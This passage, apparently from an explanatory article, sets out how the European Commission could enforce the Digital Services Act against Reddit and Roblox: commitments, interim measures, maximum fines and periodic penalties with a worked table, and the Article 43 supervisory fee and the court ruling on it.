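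Commitments also settle only the points they cover. On 18 June 2025, the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress and issued preliminary findings against it. It fined the company €550 million 13 months later.

The Commission can order interim measures if users could suffer serious harm before a case ends. The supervision page lists no such order so far. The Commission came closest with TikTok Lite, but TikTok backed down before it issued one. A fault that let adult strangers message young children on Roblox could plausibly justify an order.

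If a company doesn't offer acceptable commitments, the Commission can find that it has broken the DSA, usually with a fine. The Commission can add periodic penalties for each day the company fails to comply. If a serious breach involving crimes that threaten people's lives or safety continues after the Commission has used all its other powers, the Commission can ask the ACM to seek a Dutch court order temporarily blocking the service.

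### How large a fine could be

A fine can be up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover in the financial year before the decision. Reddit reported revenue of about $2.2 billion for 2025, and Roblox about $4.9 billion. The table shows the resulting limits, assuming the Commission counts the whole group's revenue and not only that of a European subsidiary.

| | Reddit | Roblox |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $2.2 billion | $4.9 billion |
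| Maximum fine for breaking the DSA (6%) | $132 million | $294 million |
| Maximum fine for giving the Commission false information (1%) | $22 million | $49 million |
| Maximum periodic penalty per day (5% of average daily turnover) | $0.3 million | $0.67 million |

These figures are the maximum fines the European Commission could impose. It has to set a fine in proportion to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, so a first breach that a company quickly corrected should lead to a much smaller fine. On these revenues, the Commission could not fine either company as much as it fined AliExpress, and even Temu's €200 million fine would exceed Reddit's limit.

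The limits will probably rise, because both companies are growing quickly. A fine in 2028 would depend on revenue in 2027.

Periodic penalties matter most when a company delays, because a company that saves money by delaying a change might otherwise accept a single fine as a cost of business. At the maximum rate, either company's daily penalties would take 438 days to add up to the maximum fine.

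### The supervisory fee

Under Article 43 of the DSA, the Commission also charges very large platforms an annual fee for each designated service to help cover the cost of supervising them. The fee is generally higher for services with more users. It may not exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income (profit after all costs and taxes) in the previous financial year, so a company that made a loss that year pays nothing.

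Reddit had net income of about $530 million in 2025, which would limit its fee to about $265,000. Roblox lost more than $1 billion and would owe nothing on those figures, even though it is the one under investigation. When Meta challenged its own fee, it complained that other companies have to cover the costs that loss-making platforms do not. The complaint is reasonable, since a loss-making platform can still need a lot of supervision.

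The General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok on 10 September 2025 only because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court found no error in their obligation to pay for 2023, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, de la Vega (2025) explains that the court also accepted that the Commission may use one common method based on data from outside companies.

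The Commission could correct the mistake by adopting a new delegated act (general rules that supplement the DSA) or by adding the method to its 2023 rules on fees. The Court allowed 12 months for this, starting when the judgments become final. Each side had two months and ten days to appeal, so without an appeal the 12 months would have ended around late November 2026. It is unclear whether anyone appealed, and no replacement decisions appear to be public.

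The outcome will make little financial difference to Reddit or Roblox because, regardless of how the Commission counts users, it cannot charge Roblox a fee for a year that follows a loss, or charge Reddit more than 0.05% of its net income.
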